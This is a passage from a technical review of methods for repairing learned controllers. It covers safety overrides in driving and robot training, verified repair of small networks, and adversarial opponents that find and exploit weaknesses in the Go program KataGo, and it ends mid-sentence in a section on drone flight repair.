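In the second test, a network trained on a person's driving steered a car around a simulated roundabout at 8 metres per second. The researchers added a frictionless patch of road and required the car to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it. Under the original policy, the car slid out of its lane and did not return.

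| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original policy | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Repair close to the original | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

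Both repaired policies returned to the lane without help. The naive repair also copied much of the safety controller's slow driving, while the other repair kept the original policy's speed and stayed closer to the lane centre.

The researchers then removed the ice. As a side effect of the patch, the naively repaired policy still steered inwards where the ice had been, and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The car's position, speed and heading don't directly reveal whether there is ice ahead, and the network had apparently learned to turn at that place instead of reacting to a skid. The policy that stayed close to the original kept to its lane. A safety controller left in place as an override would not have needed to intervene on the dry road, because the original policy already drove well there.

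These results come from one car on one empty roundabout. The second method compares the repaired policy with the original only in states from the icy runs, so it does not directly preserve the car's behaviour on other roads. The evidence of safety is also limited because each round of repair used only ten runs. If ten independent runs need no override, the policy could still, at 95% confidence, need one in up to 26% of runs. Formal verification could provide stronger evidence by proving that a controller is safe from a whole set of starting states.

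### Who gets credit for a rescue

An agent can also learn by reinforcement rather than imitation while a controller intervenes, but the overrides then create a credit problem. Methods such as PPO make an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected. Suppose a walking robot leans too far, a recovery policy steadies it, and the robot finishes its task. If training counts the steadying actions as the agent's own, it gives the agent credit for decisions it didn't make. If training instead records the actions the agent proposed during the rescue, it may reward actions the robot never carried out.

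Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave these steps out of the policy update. Their recovery policy takes over when the robot leaves a safe region, defined by how far its height and tilt are from an upright pose, and hands back control when the robot returns. The region starts small and grows during training. To improve the expected return J of learner and recovery policy together, they use the estimator

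∇J = E[ (sum of ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the steps where the learner acted) × return ]

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the learner's actions, the recovery policy's actions and the environment's responses. Only the probabilities of the learner's actions depend on the learner's weights, so the other factors contribute nothing to the gradient, and the recovery policy can be treated as part of the environment.

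The return still includes rewards from during and after a rescue. If leaning forward leads to a failed rescue and a fall, training penalizes the learner for leaning forward, but not for the recovery policy's subsequent actions.

The usual way to learn from another policy's actions is importance sampling, which weights each action by the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the other policy's probability. This doesn't work if the recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, because such a policy has no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues also tried importance sampling with a randomised recovery policy, capping the weights at 10. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, this gave an average reward of 793, compared with 1,325 for their estimator.

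The derivation requires the state alone to determine who acts. The safety controller in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* doesn't meet this condition, because it accepts or rejects a proposed action. The chance of an override therefore depends on the learner's weights, so the simple estimator doesn't apply.

Assigning credit correctly also doesn't fix the error in the agent's policy. Suppose an override always turns the agent right at the fork from the first section. The estimator ignores the agent's own choice there, so training doesn't correct its preference for left. If the developers later remove the override, the agent may turn left again.

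Daneshmand and colleagues therefore add an imitation term, which trains the learner to copy the recovery policy's actions only from successful rescues. They also correct the critic by calculating values during a rescue rather than estimating them. The calculation uses the rescue's outcome and, if it succeeds, the estimated value of the state where the learner regains control.

### Fewer falls during training

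SafeExplorer trains robots from scratch, so its results show how to learn alongside an override rather than how to patch a finished agent. Daneshmand and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO on three simulated robots, including Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The table shows the average number of falls per training run, over ten runs, and the number of falls during the earlier training of the recovery policy.

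| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Training the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21. These factors drop to 21, 2.0 and 2.8 if falls from training the recovery policy are included. Developers who already have a recovery policy, or reuse one for many training runs, get closer to the larger figures.

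The clearest evidence for the estimator comes from versions with the imitation term. When the recovery policy's actions counted as the learner's own, average rewards were −233 on HalfCheetah, 395 on Ant and 86 on Go1. When those steps were left out of the policy update, the averages were 4,278, 2,866 and 5,049. The estimator was not enough by itself, since a version with the corrected critic but no imitation earned only 460 on Ant and fell about 30,000 times.

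Another version looks like a counterexample because it earned more reward than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Go1, although it fell 11 times as often on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as often on Go1. This version stored the recovery policy's actions with the probabilities of the actions the learner had proposed. The mismatch pushed PPO's probability ratios towards zero during rescues, so those steps probably had little influence on the policy, and the version may have come close to leaving them out by accident.

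### How often rescues succeed

Daneshmand and colleagues trained the recovery policies from randomised poses, but the policies need to perform well in the states the learner reaches. They logged every takeover in one training run per robot and replayed the rescue from each of those states. They repeated this for a learner without the imitation term.

| Robot | Takeovers with imitation | Rescues that succeeded | Takeovers without imitation | Rescues that succeeded |
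|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80,546 | 99.8% | 338,671 | 100.0% |
| Ant | 16,366 | 91.3% | 35,150 | 70.4% |
| Go1 | 94,212 | 97.0% | 255,881 | 97.4% |

In Ant, both runs used the same recovery policy. With imitation, the learner needed less than half as many rescues, and a larger share of them succeeded, so failed rescues fell from about 10,400 to 1,400. Each version was run only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but the comparison shows that a recovery policy's success rate depends on the policy it is rescuing. Developers who patch the learner should therefore test the recovery policy again.

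A bad override can be worse than none. On Walker2D, the robot had about three times as many falls with weak recovery policies as with PPO, and these policies kept it from learning its task. The researchers recommend first testing a recovery policy in states from which the robot would otherwise fall.

### Keeping the override after the repair

To find out how much the networks had learned, Daneshmand and colleagues switched off the recovery policy and let the learner act alone. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the average reward barely changed, although Ant still fell about once in eight episodes. On Go1, the average reward dropped from 5,384 to 4,800, and the robot fell about four times in ten episodes. At the end of training, the recovery policy was still active in about 5% of Go1's steps. The researchers intend to keep it in place permanently.

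Keeping an override after a learned repair has little downside if it rarely has to act, and each remaining intervention identifies a state where the agent may need more training. But if the controller is as slow as the one in the driving experiment, the safety check must still be fast enough to run at every step.

An override also catches only the side effects that break its rule. On the dry roundabout, the naively repaired car briefly left its lane and then returned, which the five-second rule allows. The rule also allows slowing to 2.4 metres per second on the icy roundabout. Developers can find such changes by comparing the original and repaired policies with the override switched off.

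## Repairing a controller while protecting the starts it already handles

A naively repaired car left its lane on a dry roundabout that it had handled well before the repair. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) requires a repair to preserve the controller's success in the cases it already handles.

They illustrate the problem with a care robot that must reach a patient's bed within a time limit after an alarm. It arrives in time from almost anywhere, but it loiters if it starts in the kitchen. Further training might correct its behavior when it starts in the kitchen but worsen it when it starts in the living room.

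Let S(π) be the set of starting states from which policy π succeeds, and F(π) the set from which it fails. Lu and colleagues look for a new policy π′ that solves this problem:

maximise the size of { s in F(π) : π′ succeeds from s }, subject to S(π) ⊆ S(π′)

The original policy meets the condition of keeping every start it already handles, so a solution always exists, though it may repair nothing. Earlier methods required success from every start, which may be impossible for a given network. The environment here is deterministic, so a policy either always succeeds or always fails from a given start. In a random environment, developers would also have to decide how large a drop in success rate counts as a loss.

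The condition requires only that no successful start becomes a failure, so the new policy may act differently in every state. Lu and colleagues choose which starts to repair and then search over the weights for a correction, without looking for the critical states within a failing episode.

### Scoring and sorting the starts

The search needs a measure of how close each episode came to failing. Lu and colleagues write the task in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. This logic defines a robustness score, which is negative if the episode fails and grows with the margin of success.

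In one case study, an underwater vehicle scanning a pipe must keep its distance between 10 and 50 metres for 30 seconds. Its score is the smallest gap to either limit during that time. In the other, Mountain Car, the car must reach position 0.45 within 110 seconds, and its score is the furthest position it reaches minus 0.45.

There are infinitely many possible starts, so the researchers divide them into small regions. For the underwater vehicle, each region covers 0.1 metres of starting distance and one degree of heading, which gives 2,000 regions. A region counts as verified if a program called Verisig proves that every start in it succeeds. It counts as failing if at least one of 100 starts chosen at random from it fails. The remaining regions are unproven, and the method neither protects nor repairs them.

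### Random changes with a safeguard

The repair algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), takes the failing region with the highest average score, which is probably the easiest to fix. It then adds small random numbers to the network's weights and calculates

average score of the failing starts + λ × average of log(score) over the protected starts

The logarithm acts as a barrier because the penalty for each centimetre of margin lost rises steeply near failure. Cutting a protected start's margin from 2 centimetres to 1 carries the same penalty as cutting it from 2 metres to 1. Where the score is negative and the logarithm is undefined, ISAR uses a large negative number instead.

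ISAR rejects any change that makes a sampled start in a protected region fail. Otherwise, it accepts a change that raises the total and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps the search escape from solutions that no small change can improve. The probability of accepting a lower total shrinks as the search goes on. Once every sampled start in a failing region succeeds, ISAR adds that region to the protected ones and moves on to the next failing region.

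Verification is too slow to run after every change, so during the search Lu and colleagues use 100 sampled starts per region to protect the starts the controller already handles. They run Verisig again at the end to prove that the repaired controller still handles the protected regions. If a protected region failed this check, they would use more samples or a larger λ, but none failed in either case study.

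### What protection gained and cost

Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with the same kind of search without protection.

| Task and repair | Verified | Unproven | Failing | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before | 141 | 963 | 896 | | |
| Without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 730 | 9 |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 730 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, before | 366 | 11 | 523 | | |
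| Without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 189 | 29 |
| ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 123 | 0 |

ISAR repaired 81.4% of failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% in Mountain Car, and every verified region stayed verified. The researchers also tried following the gradient of the same objective instead of making random changes, but this broke at least one protected start at each of the three step sizes they tested, so it repaired nothing.

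A lost region no longer passes verification, but the controller doesn't necessarily fail there. For the underwater vehicle, the unprotected search repaired 730 of 896 failing regions and left 166 failing, so none of the nine lost regions can have had a sampled failure. In Mountain Car, it should have left 334 failing regions but left 363, so 29 regions had begun to fail. At most 11 of these can have been unproven before, so at least 18 had previously been proven successful.

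Protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions for the underwater vehicle, but in Mountain Car it reduced the number from 189 to 123. The unprotected controller even ended with more verified regions. Which controller is better depends on whether a new failure is worse than an old one that remains. A new failure is often worse, because operators may already know to avoid the old failures and may rely on the starts that used to work.

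The Mountain Car figures also suggest that ISAR had side effects in regions it didn't protect. Repairing 123 of 523 failing regions should leave 400, but the researchers report 410. Unless one of these numbers is a misprint, 10 of the 11 unproven regions began to fail.

### What a proof covers

Verisig is sound but incomplete. It starts with a region of starting states and calculates, step by step, a set that is certain to contain every state the vehicle could reach. If this set always stays within the limits, every start in the region succeeds. If it crosses a limit, the controller may be at fault, or the calculated set may be larger than the true one, so a failed verification does not prove that the controller has an error.

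A successful proof holds only for the stated task and the equations that describe the vehicle's motion. Lu and colleagues assume, for example, that measurement noise is negligible. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the vehicle keeps its previous distance from the limit, so a protected episode that used to stay five metres away could now pass within a centimetre.

Most of the repaired underwater regions have no proof. The number of verified regions rose by 32, so the evidence for at least 698 of the 730 repaired regions comes only from sampled starts. In Mountain Car, by contrast, at least 92 of the 123 repaired regions gained a proof.

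Normally, 100 random starts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that less than 3% of the region fails. However, ISAR draws the starts once and uses them both to guide the repair and to judge it, so they are not an independent test. Drawing 100 fresh starts per region after the repair would fix this with little extra work, since it needs only simulation.

### Editing one layer of a prosthesis controller

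In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) calculate a weight change directly instead of searching for one at random. Their method, NNRepLayer, repairs a network that controls the ankle of a lower-leg prosthesis. The network had learned by imitation from recordings of a healthy person walking, and some of its outputs broke safety limits.

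NNRepLayer changes the weights of a single layer and solves

minimise (squared error on the recorded data + largest weight change), subject to the safety limit holding for every supplied faulty input

The error term preserves the normal gait, and the limit is a hard constraint. The problem is slow to solve because each neuron in the later layers is either on or off for a given input, and the solver has to consider these combinations. Changing only one layer keeps the problem manageable, because changing several at once would multiply unknown weights together.

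The researchers tested a limit on the ankle angle, a limit on how fast it changes, and a rule against certain combinations of thigh and ankle angle. They used 150 samples for each repair and 2,000 others for testing. Each cell below shows the share of faulty outputs corrected, followed by the share of test samples that went from safe to faulty after the repair.

| Method | Angle limit | Rate limit | Forbidden combinations |
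|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.19% | 93% / 0.11% |
| Fine-tuning | 97% / 0.95% | 88% / 2.47% | 72% / 0.27% |
| Retraining from scratch | 98% / 0.65% | 98% / 0.28% | 76% / 0.12% |
| REASSURE | 97% / 0% | 19% / 85% | no solution |

REASSURE is an earlier method that attaches small corrective networks, each active only in part of the input space. Among the methods that change the original weights, fine-tuning had the most side effects, probably because it used only the faulty samples. Retraining on all the data came close to NNRepLayer except on the forbidden combinations.

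NNRepLayer guarantees the limit only for the inputs supplied for the repair, and its results on other inputs are measured, not guaranteed. A companion paper, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023), adds a verifier that looks for remaining violations and supplies them as inputs for the next repair. If this loop ends, the limit holds throughout the chosen set of inputs, but the loop may never end. In a test of the angle limit, the verifier checked each faulty sample together with the inputs around it. It confirmed that the limit held for 88% of the samples after the second repair and for all of them after the third.

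NNRepLayer's constraints apply to single outputs, whereas Lu and colleagues verify whole episodes. NNRepLayer therefore needs no model of how the leg and prosthesis move, but it can't prove that the wearer will walk safely. The researchers tested two of the repaired controllers in ten-minute walks on a real device, and the outputs stayed within their limits. A simpler override that clamps the output might also have worked. It would enforce limits like these for every input, although a sudden clamp could feel less smooth to the wearer.

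### Changing the action only in chosen cells

In many failures, no single output is obviously wrong. A car that follows too closely may have needed to brake several seconds earlier. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for a replacement stretch of control signals that begins before the violation, reruns the episode with it, and retrains the controller on the result. It checks that the rerun episode is safe, but has no step that protects other episodes.

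Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also look for the earlier mistake, but avoid retraining. Their controller divides the state space into a grid of cells and takes one fixed action in each. It learns by gradient descent, as a neural network does, but is equivalent to a logic circuit. A patch adds a correction in selected cells and changes nothing elsewhere, so developers know exactly which states it affects. The patch works like the look-up table in *EDGE*, except that each entry covers a whole cell and the corrected controller has to pass verification.

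The ReachECO method follows a box of possible states forward in time. If the box can reach an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for an action that prevents this. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and looks for an action there that allows one more safe step. Separate failures may call for different actions in the same cell, so a solver then looks for one action per cell that works for all the failures, preferring actions close to the original.

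When ReachECO succeeds, the controller is safe from every start in the chosen set for at least the number of steps checked. ReachECO returns no certified controller if it fails, whereas ISAR can still produce a partial repair.

In a car-following task, Kresse and colleagues repaired all five controllers they had trained. When they supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the repair took about two seconds and changed the action in 8.2% of cells. Fine-tuning the same type of controller on its failures also produced a verified controller, but it changed the action in 96.9% of cells, even though the training data included safe examples of the original behaviour. The average change in action was nine times as large with fine-tuning as with the repair.

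ReachECO also worked when given only the definition of a crash, but it then took 19 seconds and changed 12.6% of cells. The patches raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so improving safety did not reduce performance here.

In another task, a car had to avoid two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, yet it failed verification at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare errors that the runs had missed or whether the verifier had overestimated where the car could go. In the second case, the patch changed correct actions only to make a proof possible.

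### Adding an obstacle to a verified environment

A controller can also need repair because its surroundings have changed. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a controller that has a proof of safety and then add obstacles. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B that is at most zero at every start and positive in every unsafe state. It must also satisfy

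B(next state) ≤ λ B(current state), with λ between 0 and 1

If B is at most zero at one step, it is at most zero at the next, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

Lv and colleagues draw a box around each new obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first try to adapt only the certificate, in case the old policy already avoids the obstacle. If that fails, they also adjust a local copy of the policy, and as a last resort they retrain both within the box. They also check every way the system can enter or leave the box, because separate safety proofs for the inside and outside don't guarantee safety at the boundary.

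This restored the proof for all five obstacles in each of four small tasks, including Mountain Car and a pendulum. For most obstacles after the first, the repair took between 11 and 85 seconds. Retraining everything usually failed to finish within two hours. Where retraining did finish, the researchers report an average speed-up of 17.3 times, which matches the mean of three cases with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times.

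After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's reward when the obstacles did not constrain it. Some of this loss may be unavoidable if the obstacles block the best route. In one task with three obstacles, the repaired controller succeeded in all 200 test runs. A run-time override succeeded 97% of the time and needed six times as much total computing time.

### Why these methods remain small

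All the methods that prove whole episodes safe need equations for how the system moves, and the computation they require grows quickly with the number of state variables. Lu and colleagues took an average of 233 seconds to verify one region for the underwater vehicle and 1,960 seconds for Mountain Car. On their 40 processors, one pass over all regions would take about 3 hours for the vehicle and 12 hours for Mountain Car, and ISAR needs one pass before the repair and another after it. Repairing the underwater vehicle's controller took less than half an hour, excluding these passes.

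The 2,000 underwater regions divide two variables into an average of about 45 steps each. Dividing four variables as finely would give about four million regions, and verifying them once at the same speed would take nearly 30 years of processor time. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons for the underwater vehicle and 16 for the car. NNRepLayer can handle about 40 inputs because it checks only single outputs, but it took ten hours to repair a layer of 256 neurons.

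The 2026 methods are much faster on problems of this size. In a docking task, ReachECO verified episodes of more than 850 steps, and its largest repair took about an hour and changed less than 0.001% of cells. But Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as their most important challenge. Controllers of their type can already steer a simulated humanoid, so verification is the bottleneck. The robots in *EDGE* have 380 entries per state, far more than any system these teams verified.

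However, part of ISAR doesn't depend on verification. Lu and colleagues point out that developers can choose the protected starts by any rule, such as every start in the living room. Developers with a simulator could replay a fixed set of successful episodes after each update and reject any update that breaks one. This would give no proof, and it would protect other starts only as far as the chosen episodes represent them, but it would work with networks and environments of any size that developers can simulate.

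## Go programs retrained on positions they had misplayed

Replaying a fixed set of episodes after a patch doesn't show whether an agent still makes versions of the mistake that are missing from the set. After the developer of the Go program KataGo patched a serious mistake, researchers gave the program a harder test by training new opponents to look for whatever the patch had missed.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually with 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to examine possible continuations. Search effort is measured in visits, the number of positions examined before each move.

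### Rings of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could query KataGo's network for likely replies but had no access to the weights.

The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues stopped this with an override that forbids KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The opponent then lost all 1,000 test games. With the override, KataGo won 461 of 1,000 games against its original version, so it lost little strength.

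They then trained another opponent against the protected version, and this opponent learned to exploit a different mistake. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the opponent captures the ring. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

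In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. A score based on its own action values, such as the lazy gap, would probably have missed these critical states, because the estimates for the saving move and the other moves barely differ. Ordinary play hadn't exposed them either. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the mistake before.

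### Starting self-play from rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which such an attack was already under way. This is retraining from critical states, and the network learns from the results of these games which rings are in danger. The share was much smaller than the quarter or half of episodes that worked best in *RICE*, though it later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players contributed other ring positions.

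By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the patched KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against patched networks, using about 1,155 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). The retrained opponent won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, again by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on two later networks. They estimated that these networks had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training since the patch began as the May 2023 network had. The table combines both teams' results.

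| Patched network | Opponent | KataGo's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original ring opponent | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring opponent | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same opponent | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" opponent | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring opponent from the December test | 4,096 | 3% |
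| May 2024 | Gift opponent from the December test | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring opponent | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Same opponent | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 and May 2024 networks already play better than any human at 64 visits, so the opponents in those tests were not beating a weakened program.

The gift opponent exploits a mistake unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, as though KataGo could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position makes that recapture illegal, which brings one of the opponent's dead groups back to life. The network's input includes which moves the rule forbids, but KataGo still gives up the stones.

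In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift opponent and the latest ring opponent to KataGo's training. By May, neither opponent was a serious threat. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 ring opponent for only 293 more GPU-days, and the resulting opponent won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Because this training started from a ring opponent, it was not a dedicated search for other versions of the gift.

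The rise from 47% to 75% shows that more than a year of practice from ring positions had not removed the weakness. The patch did not necessarily get worse, because the opponents had trained in different ways and for different lengths of time.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patch relied on positions that people had collected. Tseng and colleagues also tried to automate the process, starting from the unpatched network and the original ring opponent. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. Then they trained the opponent to beat the new version of KataGo.

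KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each opponent at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier opponents, probably because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. As a side effect, the final network was slightly weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original network.

However, the opponent trained in the ninth round won 59% of games against this final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two opponents that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. One of them started from an early opponent that didn't use rings and still learned to build them, so a new opponent could find this weakness by itself even after nine rounds of defence.

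The two opponents search with 600 visits per move, slightly more than the 512 KataGo uses in some of these tests. This difference doesn't explain their success, because they and the gift opponent still won between 55% and 91% of games when Tseng and colleagues cut the opponents' search to 64 visits.

The opponent that won 81% of games needed about 5% as much computing as the final network, but most of the network's computing went into KataGo's original training. Within the nine rounds, training the opponents took 5,114 GPU-days and training KataGo to beat them took 282. Finding an attack therefore took about 18 times as much computing as defending against it once it was known, though the attacker still had the advantage of moving last.

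### A different kind of network

KataGo's original network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by using local patterns that fail when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They gave the program no special training on rings, and it reached the level of top human players.

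The original ring opponent, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the opponent won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness can therefore occur without convolution, although a deeper transformer or another design might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that share its misjudgements.

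A separate study they cite found that a network combining convolution with a transformer judged a set of ring positions from the original attack better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudged some.

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. They didn't test a larger design released that month because it would have required changes to their software. KataGo has since moved to transformers. In 2026, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, adopted the new network and reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The company was describing ordinary analysis, so its report doesn't show how the network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

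### Particular shapes or a general rule

Every successful attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* except the gift attack ended with the capture of a ring. The rings differed in size, location and, most of all, the shape of the group inside. One opponent built a large oblong ring, another built a ring with a small diamond-shaped group in the middle, and a third built a ring held together by pairs of stones that normally connect safely.

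These differences hardly matter to human players. The defence is usually to capture the inner group before the opponent captures the ring, and an amateur who knows this can apply it to nearly every version. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, could carry out several of the attacks himself. Using the large ring, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

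This suggests that the patches taught KataGo about particular shapes rather than the general rule. As further evidence, two patches built from different data left an overlapping weakness. The ninth-round opponent also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the network from December 2023, which it had never trained against.

The gap seems specific to rings. On an 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues set up a ring position that Black was winning, but their transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% with 512 visits. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. In a comment on the 2023 forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer says that in many positions, breaking the ring corrects the estimate even if the inner group remains surrounded.

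The other explanation is that KataGo needed more varied examples. Tseng and colleagues consider this possible, since defending against every fixed attack took little compute. Nine opponents are a small sample. If rings differed in only six features with three options each, there would be 729 combinations, and a trained opponent tends to keep using one that works.

Some of the evidence supports partial generalisation. Over the first four rounds, KataGo steadily improved against the ring opponent from the December 2023 test, which it never trained against. The improvement then stopped, but this doesn't prove that variety had stopped helping. Three of the next four training opponents did poorly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, so the later rounds may have taught it little.

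Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity in a ring position and in the same position with the ring broken. The largest differences were in a few parts of one layer, where KataGo's first patch had changed activity in a similar way. The patch had apparently affected how the network processes rings, not just which moves it chooses in memorised positions.

If KataGo were close to learning the general rule, new attacks should become harder to find. The evidence is mixed. Against Wu's patch, the last attack needed less additional training than the two before it, although the training methods differed. In the nine-round experiment, the first three opponents each took between 238 and 439 GPU-days to train, while the fourth and ninth each took over 1,000.

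Extra starting positions had fixed a narrower mistake before. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence in one corner of the board, until the developer added positions from it to the training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was trained without these positions and lost a game to a professional who played that opening. A single opening has far fewer variations than a ring, so examples can cover it more easily.

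The patches clearly generalised beyond exact copies of their training positions, but not to every ring that a person would recognise as the same problem. Nobody in these studies trained KataGo on a much larger collection of positions, so we don't yet know whether that would fix the remaining failures.

### Testing a patch with a newly trained opponent

With the same number of visits, the network from May 2024 lost 3% of its games to the ring opponent from the December test and 75% to the new one. The results can differ this much because the effect of a patch depends on which states the patched agent reaches, and in a game, those states depend partly on the opponent.

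A newly trained opponent is a harder test than a fixed set of new positions. If a patch corrects 99% of ring shapes, a test on 100 randomly chosen shapes has a 37% chance of finding no failure. But an opponent that learns to build one of the uncorrected shapes can win with it repeatedly.

For the same reason, its win rate is a poor measure of how often the mistake occurs in ordinary use. Someone who analyses normal games with KataGo will rarely see such a ring. A developer who wants to know the average benefit of a patch needs a sample of typical episodes, but a trained opponent is the better test if somebody may deliberately steer the agent towards its mistakes.

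A failed attack is also weak evidence that a patch is complete. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the two separate opponents against their final network, the network would have looked nearly safe at 4,096 visits, even though the ninth-round opponent won 59% of games at that setting. An opponent's progress during training is also hard to predict. The original ring opponent improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with search. Developers who use this test should train several opponents from different starting points and report how much computing each one used and how much search the patched agent used.

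## Drones and robots trained on their repaired episodes

Patching an agent can expose new failures even without an opponent trained to find them. A drone's flight ends at its first crash, which hides any mistakes it would have made further along the route. *AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore repairs a drone's failed flights, trains the drone on the repairs, and repeats the process with the failures that remain.

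The drone follows written instructions to reach a target. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and text and outputs movements. The policy first learned by imitating expert flights and was then trained on repaired episodes, also by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. All the flights are simulated. A flight succeeds if the drone lands within 20 metres of the target in at most 200 actions.

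### Flying on from each possible repair

By the time a drone is about to hit a wall, it may be too late to turn. Wu and colleagues therefore look for repairs at points 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions before the end of each failed flight. They draw 2,400 of these points at random in each round. In the first round, they found a repair at 64% of the points one action before a collision and at 56% of the points 16 actions before.

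At each point, the simulator restores the drone's state and tries up to eight actions. These are the original action, up to four others sampled from the policy, and three proposed by simple rules, such as climbing or steering away from obstacles. After each one, the current policy flies on until it has taken 8 to 20 actions or the flight ends. The score is

progress towards the target in metres − 100 if the flight fails + 20 if it succeeds

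A repair's score is a rough estimate of the action value under the current policy, so a repair scores well only if the drone can already handle what comes next. In one example, a sharp turn left the drone about six metres behind where the alternatives put it after two actions, but the alternatives then led to crashes into a palm tree.

To pass, a repair must either avoid failure and bring the drone at least four metres closer to the target, or end in a successful landing. It must pass again in a second flight, and the original action must either fail again or score at least four points less than the best repair. These two checks guard against lucky wins like those that could enter the table in *EDGE*, but they made no clear difference here. After one round, the success rate was 57.6% with them and 58.4% without.

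Testing each action by flying on from it mattered much more. Training the drone to copy a randomly chosen rule-based action at every point raised its success rate from 46.4% to 49.2%. Training it on only the rule-based actions that passed the test raised the rate to 61.6%. Copying the obstacle-avoidance rule at every point lowered the rate to 39.8%.

### Imitating the policy's own good behaviour

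The verified repairs are unusual actions. The drone turns in 30% of them, for example, and a policy trained only on repairs may start turning too often everywhere. Wu and colleagues therefore also train it on 1,990 states from successful flights, where it learns to reproduce what the current policy already does. The loss is

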